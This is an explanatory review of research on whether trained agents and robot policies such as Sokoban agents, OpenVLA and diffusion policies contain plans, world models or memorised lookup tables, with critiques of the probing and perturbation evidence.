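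Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that runs its own search to pursue a goal. The search does not quite match the reward. Training penalised every move, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the forward and backward parts of that plan meet sooner. The researchers used this mechanism to make it choose the longer route.

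The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear interpretation and most of the analysis concerns a single network. However, four other separately trained networks had the same kinds of connections.

### Maps in a memory without a grid

Even before training, a DRC agent's memory has the same layout as the board, which may make a plan in that form unusually easy to learn. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents with an ordinary LSTM memory, which has no spatial layout. The agents moved through simulated copies of real houses towards a given point. They received the position of that point and their own position and heading, but no images and no signal when they hit a wall.

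The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of attempts in houses they had never visited. They almost always failed without memory, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. An agent that always takes the shortest route scores 100 per cent for path efficiency. These agents scored only 62.9 per cent because they spent much of their time following walls.

Wijmans and colleagues then took an agent's memory at the end of a journey and gave it to a second agent at the start of the same journey. The second agent, which had trained with memories transferred this way, scored 85.0 per cent. It cut out the first agent's detours and did equally well when it travelled the route in reverse. Shortcuts would be harder to find with a memory that held only a list of past moves.

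The memory accounts for only part of the rise from 62.9 to 85.0 per cent, though. The fairer comparison is with second agents trained with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. Agents given the real memory did 13 percentage points better than both groups.

A separate network could also draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when it used an untrained agent's memory. The overlap is the area both plans mark as open floor, divided by the area that either marks. The drawings often included parts of the house the agent had never entered, but some of this came from what the drawing network had learned about houses. For instance, if the agent had followed one wall, the network tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor.

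These results are good evidence that the memory contains spatial information that a similar agent can use. They are weaker evidence that the original agent used it as a map, because Wijmans and colleagues did not test whether moving a wall in the memory would make the agent walk around the wall's new position.

When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on agents with depth cameras, they found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suspect that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution. Training in a single house had a similar effect on the blind agents, which memorised the shortest paths, succeeded every time in that house and failed every time in new ones.

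### Editing what a value function receives

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for a learned model in a different part of a model-free agent, the critic. This network estimates during training how much reward is still to come from the current situation. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which it gathers materials, makes tools and earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. They changed one detail of the situation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

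Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 moments just before an agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic has learned the rule, its value estimate should be highest when both are present. It was highest in 95.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a random ranking. The same test with iron and a stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.7 per cent of cases. In 82 to 83 per cent of cases, nearby water or food raised the estimate most when the character was in poor health and short of that resource.

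In 89.1 per cent of the episodes, giving the character a late-game inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both early and late scenes. The critic apparently treats a full inventory as a sign that few rewards remain. This shortcut is usually right, but it is not a rule of the game, and it can hide other knowledge. For example, a wooden pickaxe makes stone collectable, yet the critic typically gives a lower estimate to a scene with stone when the character has the pickaxe.

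Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. The diamond test supports a narrower conclusion, because in each of those moments the character was facing the diamond, one action away from the reward. The critic could have recognised a valuable combination without predicting the next state. The value function of the Google door robot raised the same problem. The critic also helps train the policy but does not choose the actions, so a rule that affects its estimate need not affect what the policy does.

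### From the board to a robot

The Sokoban results make it more plausible that a robot policy could learn to plan without a built-in model, but finding the plan would be much harder. In a DRC agent, researchers know where to look for information about a particular square because the layers have the shape of the board. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a Sokoban agent with no recurrent memory, but its layers had that shape too. They expect this way of locating plans to fail in the plain layered networks that often control simulated bodies. An experimenter would have to probe whole layers of those networks, and such probes have so many weights that they need stricter controls, such as random labels.

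Plans are also easier to find in Sokoban because it has so few moves. A box can leave a square in only four directions, so an experimenter can easily list what a plan might contain. A robot's joints can move at any speed, and an experimenter who looks for the wrong description of its future movements may miss a plan that is there. This can happen even in a simple game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, where the character eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and found little sign of the kind of movement plan they had easily found in Sokoban. Probes did better when they covered only the next 16 moves, but the researchers suspect that even this 16-move description only roughly matches what the agent represents.

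A Sokoban agent sees the whole board, and nothing on it moves unless the character does, but a robot at a door cannot see how heavy the door is or whether it is latched. If editing the robot's memory changed its actions, the experimenter would have to determine whether the edit had changed its plan or its estimate of the door.

Planning ahead also matters more in Sokoban than in opening most doors. The ETH Zurich robot could miss the handle and try again, and it corrected its movements 50 times a second, so it may never have needed to plan far ahead. Learned plans seem more likely in robot tasks where an early mistake is hard to undo, such as packing a crate where the largest item must go in first.

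## Probes for predictions of the future in OpenVLA

In Sokoban, researchers could read an agent's plans for its own moves. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) searched OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, for predictions of how the scene in front of a robot would change. They concluded that OpenVLA had developed an implicit world model.

OpenVLA has about 7 billion weights. At each step it receives an instruction and one camera image, with no memory of earlier images. It outputs seven numbers that control how the hand moves and turns and what the gripper does. Its developers trained it to imitate recorded demonstrations by real robots, and *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that this training included no simulated data. OpenVLA never practised by trial and error, so the study by Molinari and colleagues is about what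 a policy can learn by copying actions. They describe the training as policy-based reinforcement learning because they class imitation as a special case of it.

### What the probes had to predict

OpenVLA divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Averaging these lists gives a single list, eₜ, for the whole scene at step t. The probes had to predict how this list would change over the next K steps:

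Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

Molinari and colleagues tried K = 1, 3, 10 and 30. They chose the change as the target because successive images are so similar that a probe could predict eₜ₊₁ well by copying eₜ.

The data were 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each of the benchmark's four suites of tasks, with 66,931 steps in all. At each step, the researchers recorded the activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 and averaged them over the patches, which left 4,096 numbers per layer. They trained linear probes, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, and nonlinear probes with two layers. The score was

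R² = 1 − Σ‖Δe − Δê‖² / Σ‖Δe − Δē‖²

where Δê is the probe's prediction and Δē is the average change. A probe that always predicts the average change scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes reached these scores on test data:

| LIBERO suite | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.515 |
| Goal | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
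| Object | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.551 | 0.667 |
| Spatial | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.621 |

Over one step, the best probes' squared error was only 9 to 18 per cent lower than that of always predicting the average. Over 30 steps, it was 52 to 67 per cent lower. Molinari and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement over one step to noise, which is large compared with the real change in the embedding from one step to the next. The improvement shrank again beyond about 100 steps. Linear probes did better than nonlinear ones in 42 of 48 comparisons.

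### The comparison with the input

A probe might compute the coming change itself from a description of the present scene. To check this, Molinari and colleagues also trained probes on the embeddings eₜ, before the later layers had processed them. The best probes trained on activations scored higher than the embedding probes in all 16 combinations of suite and K. The researchers say this comparison establishes a causal link between the model's computations and a world model.

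The comparison shows only that the activations make the coming change easier to read. In 12 of the 16 cases, the winning probe received the embeddings as well as the activations, so it had all of the baseline's input plus thousands more numbers. It was also the best of a larger set of candidates, since the researchers could choose among four layers.

Averaging over the patches may also have weakened the baseline, because the average of the embeddings loses much of the information about where things are. OpenVLA's layers combine information from different patches before the averaging, so the averaged activations may still reflect, for example, that the gripper is to the left of the bowl. A probe on the activations could then outperform the baseline because they contain more information about the present scene, even if they contain no predictions. Giving the baseline probe the separate patch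 embeddings would test this.

Molinari and colleagues also ran permutation tests, shuffling the true changes 100 times so that they no longer matched the activations. Of the 128 combinations of layer, type of probe, suite and K, 123 had a positive R², and all of these passed. The scores are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but a probe that only detected how far the task had progressed would also have passed.

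### Earlier and fine-tuned versions

The researchers found little evidence of a world model in an earlier version, OpenVLA v0.1, where probes trained on the embeddings sometimes did better than probes trained on the activations. They take this as a hint that the world model emerges as training progresses.

However, v0.1 is a different network, not an early snapshot of the final *OpenVLA*. According to its model card, the OpenVLA team trained it as an early development model, using 800,000 robot episodes, the language model Vicuña v1.5 and the visual encoder SigLIP. The final *OpenVLA* used 970,000 demonstrations, the language model Llama 2 and a second visual encoder alongside SigLIP. Any of these differences could explain the result. Because the encoders differ, the probes were also predicting a different list of numbers for each model. Comparing OpenVLA with the same network before any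 robot training would be more informative.

Versions of OpenVLA with further training on LIBERO also gave weaker evidence of a world model than the main model did. This fits poorly with the idea that the world model makes OpenVLA competent, because these are the versions that can do the tasks. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) lists a success rate of 76.5 per cent on LIBERO for fine-tuned OpenVLA, though such policies often fail when someone moves the objects. Molinari and colleagues instead conclude that a world model needs broad and varied training data.

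### Predicting one's own course

Even a perfect score would leave open what OpenVLA had learned. If we ignore chance for simplicity, we can write the transition function as T(s, a). A policy π picks one action in each state, so a recording of that policy shows only

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ)) = F(sₜ)

F takes no action as input. It describes how events unfold under this policy, whereas T also covers the actions the policy never takes.

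Suppose a robot always closes its gripper and lifts when a bowl is between its fingers. From recordings of this robot, one can learn that the bowl is about to rise, but not whether it would slide or tip over if the arm pushed it sideways. Two transition functions that disagree about the push can fit the recordings equally well.

Variation in the robot's behaviour helps only if the predictor takes the action into account. Suppose the robot closes the gripper nine times in ten, and the bowl rises exactly when the gripper closes. A predictor that averages over the robot's actions gives the bowl a 90 per cent chance of rising, while one that predicts separately for each action gives 100 per cent if the gripper closes and 0 if it stays open. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of predictor, and only the second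 represents what the actions do.

The OpenVLA probes could succeed without either kind of predictor inside the policy. If the activations indicate that the arm is about to move left, a probe can learn from thousands of examples how the embedding changes when the arm moves left. The probe would then contain the knowledge of what the action does. The activations might also indicate only the stage of the task. In LIBERO, a grasp is usually followed by a lift and then by a move towards the target, so a probe could predict a good deal about the next 30 steps from the stage. This would also explain why the scores rise with K.

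Another study of OpenVLA shows that predicting the future can be easy without a model of how things move. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran a fine-tuned OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks and trained a classifier to predict from its activations which runs would fail. In the first 80 steps, the classifier rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The activations came from layer 0, where the language-model part of the network has done little processing. But OpenVLA succeeded in 80 per cent of its attempts at one task and 12 per cent at another, so a classifier could make a useful forecast just by recognising the task.

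Molinari and colleagues do not separate the robot's own course from the effects of other actions. Their mathematical argument concerns F, and they explicitly assume a fixed policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear calculation on enough features, fitted to enough data, can predict the future of such a system to any desired accuracy. The features need not come from a policy, and they call their use of OpenVLA's activations a practical heuristic. They also note that model-based and model-free predictions become the same as features and data increase without limit. This is a good reason to think that recordings of a single policy cannot show whether the policy contains a model.

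### Trying other actions from the same state

A simulator makes it possible to observe the actions a policy did not take. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, saved a simulator's full state and ran it forward twice, once with an action a and once with a reference action a₀, usually doing nothing. They then trained a world model to predict the difference between the two futures,

Δz = zᵃ − zᵃ⁰

where z is the model's internal description of the scene. Everything else was identical in the two runs, so the difference is due to the action. In one experiment, this training reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4 per cent compared with a control model. The control had trained on both futures of every pair but never compared them. Even a network built to predict the future may therefore learn the effects of actions less well than its ordinary prediction error suggests.

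The same method would work for OpenVLA, because Rogers and colleagues already restore saved LIBERO states to see how often the policy recovers from them. An experimenter could run several actions from each state, including ones OpenVLA would not choose, and train a probe to predict each result from the activations and the action. A second probe would predict the same results from the unaveraged image embeddings and the action. If the first probe did better, even on actions OpenVLA would not choose, the activations would contain information about the scene that matters for the effects of actions in general, such as whether the gripper has a firm hold. This would not show that OpenVLA compares the results of different actions before it moves.

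### Erasing a prediction

Molinari and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. They explain that averaging over the patches prevented it, and that working with separate patches would have needed much more computing power. Interventions on OpenVLA are feasible, though. Rogers and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Häon and others found directions in the model's activations that can steer the robot.

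Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, ran the missing experiment on a different policy, Fast-WAM. It was trained to predict future images as well as to imitate actions, but it outputs only actions when it runs on the robot. As expected, this training made the future easier to read from the activations, especially in the deeper layers.

Wang and colleagues then isolated the part of the future change that the robot's action and joint readings could not explain, since a probe might otherwise just be reading the intended action. They erased the directions that carried this remainder from the activations that the action-producing part of the network receives, four layers at a time. A probe could then no longer read the remainder from those layers, but the robot's actions hardly changed. The effect was about the same as erasing random directions,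 and smaller than changing the random numbers from which Fast-WAM generates an action. Most of this information about the future was apparently encoded but unused, although copies in other layers might have made up for the loss, since the action-producing part reads from all of them.

RelayWAM is a version with an added component that passes information from the deeper visual layers to the part that produces actions. The same erasure clearly changed RelayWAM's actions, so the method can detect information that a policy uses. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes and instructions, training to predict the future raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points without the new component and by 15.6 points with it.

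Fast-WAM's result shows that a policy can contain readable information about the future, beyond its own next action, and barely use it. The result does not apply directly to OpenVLA, which has a different design and was not trained to predict images.

### Reading the present scene

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA for the present state of the scene. They used a version fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, in which the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. They used linear probes to predict whether statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the gripper is holding the bowl" were true. Some statements concerned the robot's next subgoal, such as moving towards the plate. They started with 224 statements about objects and 12 about actions, and dropped those that were almost always true or almost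 always false.

Lu and colleagues recorded five successful episodes for each of the ten tasks and trained separate probes for objects and actions on each of 33 layers. Both kinds of probe were more than 90 per cent accurate in most layers, but much less accurate in layer 0. They had expected information about objects to appear in earlier layers than information about actions, but found no such pattern.

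They warn that their data made the task easy. Every object except the two bowls started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always carried a bowl to the plate. The accuracies are also hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers did not balance true and false cases, so a probe can be right most of the time by always giving the more common answer, as in Sokoban.

Using only successful episodes is also a problem. In these episodes, the bowl is in the gripper soon after the gripper closes, so a probe for "holding the bowl" may be detecting the gripper's position or the stage of the task. Runs in which the bowl slips out would distinguish these possibilities. If the activations track the bowl, the probe's output should change when the bowl falls, even if the arm keeps moving towards the plate. Lu and colleagues used their probes to monitor the robot and did not alter its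 activations, so their study does not test whether OpenVLA uses the information the probes detect.

### Encoders that make the state easier to read

If policies depend on a description of the scene, they should do better when their visual input makes the scene's state easier to read. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* with nine visual encoders, the networks that turn camera images into features for a policy. They trained linear layers on each encoder's features to predict the simulator's state, including the positions, orientations, shapes and materials of objects, the lighting and the robot's joint angles. Separately, they trained a policy on top of each encoder and measured the policy's success.

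Encoders that made the state easier to read generally led to better policies. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 in four simulated settings and averaged 0.75, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means there is no linear trend. The best alternative predictor, the success of policies trained on only five demonstrations per task, averaged 0.35. Each correlation is quite uncertain because it is based on only nine encoders. By the usual approximation, a value of 0.69 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.05 to 0.93. The agreement across four settings makes a real relationship more likely, and a small test with five encoders on a real robot showed a similar one.

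This is useful for choosing an encoder, but it reveals little about how any particular policy works. The linear layers read the encoder's features before the policy has processed them, and the policy may ignore the object's position even if the features contain it. Encoders also differ in many ways, so one that suits the simulator's images may make positions easier to read and also provide other cues that the policy relies on. Dong and colleagues' measure also covers only the state in the current image, not transitions.

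They also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. They trained five of the encoders to predict the state while learning the task with the policy, and success rose in every case, by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Learning to represent the state therefore seems to help, as it did for the robot hand that learned to reconstruct the object it was rotating. In both cases, though, the extra training might have helped in other ways.

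For a single policy, an experimenter could compare the probe's errors with the robot's. If the policy relies on the object position that the probe reads, the gripper should tend to close too far left in trials where the probe's estimate of the bowl's position is too far left. The experimenter could then shift the encoded position by 2 cm without moving the bowl and check whether the gripper misses by a similar distance.

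## Whether diffusion policies are lookup tables

A policy trained by imitation might not need a model of its task if it could recall what people did in similar situations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that diffusion policies, a widely used kind of imitation policy, do almost exactly this when trained on few demonstrations. On this account, the policy finds the training image most similar to the current camera view and repeats the actions recorded with it.

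### From noise to a sequence of actions

A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of actions and refines it step by step until it suits the camera image. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method from image generators, which turn random pixels into pictures in a similar way.

The training program takes a recorded action sequence A and the image o that goes with it, adds random noise ε to the actions, and trains a network to predict that noise. The loss is

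L = mean of (ε − ε̂(o, A + ε, k))²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction and k indicates how strong the noise is. To act, the policy draws a completely random sequence and repeatedly applies the step

Aₖ₋₁ = α (Aₖ − γ ε̂(o, Aₖ, k) + n)

Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, n. The designers fix α, γ and the strength of n in advance. The last step gives A₀, a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out the first part, looks again and generates a new sequence.

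A network can minimise this loss by recalling the actions in its training data. Suppose an image appears only once in the data, with the action "move 10 cm right". If the noisy version of that action is 16 cm, the noise must be +6 cm, and if it is −3 cm, the noise must be −13 cm. The network gets the lowest loss by always predicting the difference from 10 cm, and the refinement then leads to 10 cm from any starting point. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that a network that minimised the loss exactly would respond to each training image only with actions stored for that image. But the loss does not determine how the network responds to a new image, so finding that out takes an experiment.

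### Thirty cups

Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million weights but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, so they have ample room to memorise the demonstrations. He et al. trained one to grasp a cup with a real robot arm. They recorded one demonstration for each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

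To measure recall, they compared each path the robot took, τ, with the demonstrations:

S = 1 − d(τ, τ₁) / d(τ₁, τ₂)

Here τ₁ is the closest demonstration, τ₂ is the second closest, and d is the average distance between two paths. A perfect replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5. If the demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the robot's path is 1 cm from the nearer one, the score is 0.9.

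With the cup at a training position, scores were close to 1, but any well-trained policy should manage that. With the cup between training positions, the robot's path still closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations, whereas a policy that had learned how the reach depends on the cup's position would have produced a path between them. The robot also kept to demonstrated paths when the researchers moved the cup slowly through the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view. The score does not measure whether the actions were good, and He and colleagues do not claim they were.

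They also replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The robot still followed a path close to one of the demonstrations, whereas they would have expected a policy that generalised to move erratically. This is weaker evidence of recall than it seems, because the wrist camera still showed the real scene and the cup was at a training position, so the policy could have found the right actions from the wrist camera alone. Across seven altered scenes, which also included unfamiliar objects and changed lighting, the policy chose the correct demonstration five times. The other two times, it apparently replayed a demonstration for a different cup position, which is better evidence of recall.

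### The Action Lookup Table

He and colleagues then built a policy that is a lookup table by design. Their Action Lookup Table (ALT) has an encoder that turns the two camera images, and in some versions the position of the hand, into a list of numbers. They trained the encoder to produce similar lists for two altered copies of the same moment (with different cropping or colours, for example) and dissimilar lists for different moments. ALT stores the list for every moment in the demonstrations. When the robot runs, ALT finds the stored list most similar to the current one and returns the actions that followed that moment in the demonstration. If the similarity is below a set threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar.

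For comparison, they also tested a simpler table that looks for the nearest match among the raw pixels. All three methods identified the right demonstration every time when the cup was at a training position, but they differed in how often the robot completed the grasp:

| Method | Grasps completed (per cent) | Time per decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100 | 2.65 |
| ALT | 100 | 0.009 |
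| Nearest match in raw pixels | 63.3 | 0.09 |

The ALT model took up 45.5 MB and the diffusion policy 5.3 GB, over 100 times as much. ALT was also about 300 times faster, though much of that advantage may come from how the diffusion policy was run. Chi and colleagues reported that a diffusion policy took 0.1 seconds per decision on an ordinary graphics card when it used 10 refinement steps instead of 100. ALT would be about 11 times faster than that. ALT's table also grows with every demonstration, while a diffusion policy stays the same size. He and colleagues say in a later workshop version that ALT will probably not scale well to large datasets.

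The equal success rates are weak evidence about how the diffusion policy works, because they come from cup positions used in training. The similarity scores are stronger evidence because some come from positions where a lookup table and a policy with a model of grasping should behave differently.

### How recalled pieces can correct errors

Unlike the stored-arc controller described earlier, a policy that recalls short pieces can correct its errors, because it looks again after each one. Imagine a robot with this table for a door handle:

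| Stored image | Stored actions |
|---|---|
| Open gripper 20 cm left of the handle | Move 10 cm right |
| Open gripper 10 cm left of the handle | Move 10 cm right |
| Open gripper around the handle | Close the gripper and turn the handle |
| Closed gripper on a turned handle | Pull |

Someone bumps the arm, leaving the gripper 18 cm from the handle. The nearest entry is for 20 cm, so the gripper moves 10 cm right and is now 8 cm away. The nearest entry is now for 10 cm, and the next move takes the gripper 2 cm too far. If the gripper opens wide enough, the handle is still between its fingers, so the robot closes them and turns the handle. If the handle then slips out and springs back, the robot sees it beside the gripper, and the third entry applies again once the gripper has reopened. An observer would see the robot recover from a push and try again after a slip, but no entry in the table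 describes either event.

The table works only if it has stored an action close enough to what the situation needs. If the handle were 15 cm higher than in any demonstration, no stored action would move the gripper up to it. The table also couldn't correct the 2 cm overshoot for a narrow gripper.

A policy can also combine a table with a learned correction. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost et al., 2026) describes a policy that retrieves several nearby demonstrations and gives a network their actions, along with the difference between each stored situation and the current one. For the gripper 8 cm from the handle, such a network could learn to shorten the stored 10 cm move by 2 cm. The policy would still depend on stored examples but would also contain a rule for how the action should change with the handle's position.

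### A task that defeats one lookup table

If diffusion policies were just lookup tables, an explicit lookup table should do about as well on harder tasks. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. Their table averaged the actions from the five most similar stored situations, giving closer matches more weight. It succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time across the four action-sequence lengths they tried. Flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies and also refine noise into actions, averaged 54 to 75 per cent, depending on the network design.

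This is good evidence against that particular table, but ALT works differently. It searches a space that training has shaped for lookup, and it returns one stored sequence instead of an average, which could easily spoil a precise insertion. A fairer test would run ALT on Tool-Hang. Pan and colleagues accept that a lookup table might explain success on simpler tasks, such as picking up a can.

Their results also weaken another of He and colleagues' arguments. He and colleagues held back a third of their data and found that the loss on it was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy still could not reproduce its training actions accurately. They concluded that a diffusion policy has to overfit, fitting its training data at the expense of new data. But Pan and colleagues found that error on held-back data is a poor guide to success at the task. When they increased the refinement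 steps in one flow policy from one to nine, its success on Tool-Hang rose from 36 to 58 per cent, while its error on held-back demonstrations stayed the same.

### Recall and the size of the dataset

A toy experiment by He and colleagues suggests that whether a diffusion network recalls its training examples depends on how many it has. They trained a large network to generate points along the outline of a star. With few training points it reproduced those points, and with 100,000 it filled in the whole outline.

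Chew Chia and colleagues measured the change more carefully, using an artificial task in which observations and actions each consist of 16 numbers. One number in the observation determines which values are valid for the first number of the action. The other 15 numbers in the action are random, so a policy can match all 16 numbers of a stored action only if it has memorised that action. They counted an output as recalled if it was much closer to a stored action than two demonstrator actions for the same observation usually are to each other.

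When trained on 1,000 examples, each with a different observation, the policy mostly recalled actions from its training data. Recall fell almost to zero with 100,000 examples, and the policy gave valid actions in about the right proportions. The network and training procedure were the same, so the amount of data made the difference. With more examples, observations with similar values of the relevant number lie close enough together for the network to learn what they have in common.

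One result fits He and colleagues' account less well. Chew Chia and colleagues tested the policy trained on 1,000 examples on observations increasingly far from its training data, and it returned stored actions less and less. It still produced essentially one action for each observation, but no longer a stored one. A true lookup table would have returned a stored action at any distance. The cup policy may behave more like a table because real grasping paths resemble one another far more than lists of random numbers do, or because its new scenes were not far enough from the training scenes.

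We also can't convert 100,000 examples into a number of robot demonstrations, because a camera image has far more than 16 numbers and consecutive moments of one demonstration are nearly identical. In a simulated truck-unloading task, Chew Chia and colleagues trained a policy on 370,000 examples from 2,000 problems. In one test scene with four possible grasps, all ten actions they sampled from the policy approached the same grasp. The policy had not learned the demonstrator's range of choices, though this does not show that it was recalling a stored action. The researchers leave open whether the largest robot models have enough data to avoid memorisation.

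Data from other tasks may help. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the researchers trained two other kinds of policy on the same demonstrations. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which also outputs short action sequences, interpolated between the demonstrated paths but coped badly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a VLA with extensive earlier training, interpolated too and coped well with unfamiliar scenes. In their conference slides, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes more cautiously, as a mix of interpolation and memorisation. Since ACT interpolated, a small dataset does not by itself force a policy to recall. The type of network and its earlier training also matter.

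Some diffusion policies succeed in situations their demonstrations didn't cover. *DROM* (2026) reports that its policy could handle objects at positions and orientations outside the demonstrated range, and concludes that the policy had learned manipulation behaviours instead of memorising paths. The range extended only slightly in height, which had hardly varied in training. But a policy could also succeed at a new position by recalling a stored grasp, if it represents movements relative to the object. To check for this, one would have to compare the policy's movements with those in the demonstrations, as He and colleagues did.

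### What a lookup would leave in the network

A policy that only recalls actions may still represent the current scene. For ALT to retrieve the right demonstration, its encoder must produce different numbers for different cup positions, and a probe might well recover the cup's position from them. The encoder could then contain a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, even if the policy never predicts what a grasp will do.

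He and colleagues' evidence concerns the policy's outputs, so it does not establish that the network searches for the nearest training image. An intervention could test this. Let z₁ and z₂ be the diffusion policy's own image features for two cups 10 cm apart, both at training positions. The experimenter would replace the features with the mixture

z = (1 − λ) z₁ + λ z₂

and raise λ from 0 to 1. A lookup table should keep returning the first demonstration and then switch abruptly to the second. A policy that had learned how the reach depends on the cup's position should shift its path gradually, perhaps by about 3 cm when λ is 0.3. Since a mixture of features may not match any real scene, the experimenter should also move a real cup between the two positions in 1 cm steps and check that the path changes in the same way.

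## Moving the objects in the LIBERO benchmark

A researcher can move a cup and watch where the robot reaches without access to the network's activations. Researchers have run such perturbation tests on many VLAs in LIBERO, where a program can rearrange the scene before each trial. Some policies that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of the standard trials failed every trial after the objects changed places.

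### Training and test scenes that match

The usual LIBERO test has 40 tasks, in four suites of ten. Developers train a policy on 50 demonstrations of each task and test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that a test trial has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as the demonstrations. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and the differences are too small to notice.

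Suppose the butter always stands within 1 cm of one spot. One policy could find the butter in the camera image and reach for it, while another reaches for the spot whatever stands there. If the gripper tolerates a 1 cm error, both policies pass every test. Their actions also match the demonstrations about equally well, so imitation training hardly favors using the image to locate the butter. An experimenter can tell the two policies apart by moving the butter 20 cm and watching whether the gripper goes to the butter or to the old spot.

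### Objects that change places

Zhou and colleagues changed LIBERO's tasks in five ways. They altered the look or size of objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, set a different task in the same scene, or changed the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA and two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. They report that all three scored above 90 per cent on the standard tasks, although OpenVLA scored 76.5 per cent in other studies.

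In the position test, objects swap places, so a robot that reaches for the usual spot finds a different object there. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time in the Goal suite and between 8 and 20 per cent in the other three.

In some example trials, the robot was told to pick up the salad dressing. It reached for the bottle's usual place even when the bottle was gone, and when a can of alphabet soup stood there, it grasped the soup. It made much the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorised movements. These examples support that conclusion better than the success rates do, because a robot can fail for many reasons, but we would expect a policy that has stored the bottle's location to reach there even when the bottle is missing.

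### A different target in a familiar scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. π0 scored 94.2 per cent on the standard tasks and 81.4 per cent with new backgrounds, but only 13.8 per cent with a different camera view and 6.0 per cent with a different starting posture.

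The camera result does not fit the simplest account of memorisation, in which a policy replays a path without using the image. Moving the camera leaves the correct movements unchanged, so such a policy would still pass. π0 must therefore depend on the image somehow. It may use the image to steer in a way that works only from the training viewpoint, or it may need a familiar view to recall the right path.

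π0 scored 68.9 per cent under layout changes, far above its zero in LIBERO-PRO's position test. One reason is that the layout category also includes trials in which extra objects appear and the target stays put. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, several models lost little from the extra objects but much more when the target moved.

In another test, they kept the scene but named a different object in it as the target. For example, the instruction named the butter instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the trials they examined, the robot carried out the original task, such as picking up the soup and putting it in the basket.

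This is strong evidence that the instruction did not select the target, but weaker evidence about whether the policy represents where things are. A policy could locate the soup accurately and steer by that location, yet choose the soup because it was always the target in this scene during training.

### Why an average over all changes misleads

A perturbation test provides evidence only if the competing explanations predict different results. When the soup has a new label or the instruction is reworded, a policy that replays its old path can still pass, because that path still leads to the soup. Passing therefore does not distinguish this policy from one that looks for the soup.

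Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, therefore split the LIBERO-PRO scores. RageVLA is their own policy, and the other figures come from the benchmark's public leaderboard:

| Success rate (per cent) | Appearance or wording changed | Positions or task changed | All five kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95 | 0 | 52 |
| π0 | 90 | 0 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 11 | 53 |
| RageVLA | 83 | 55 | 72 |

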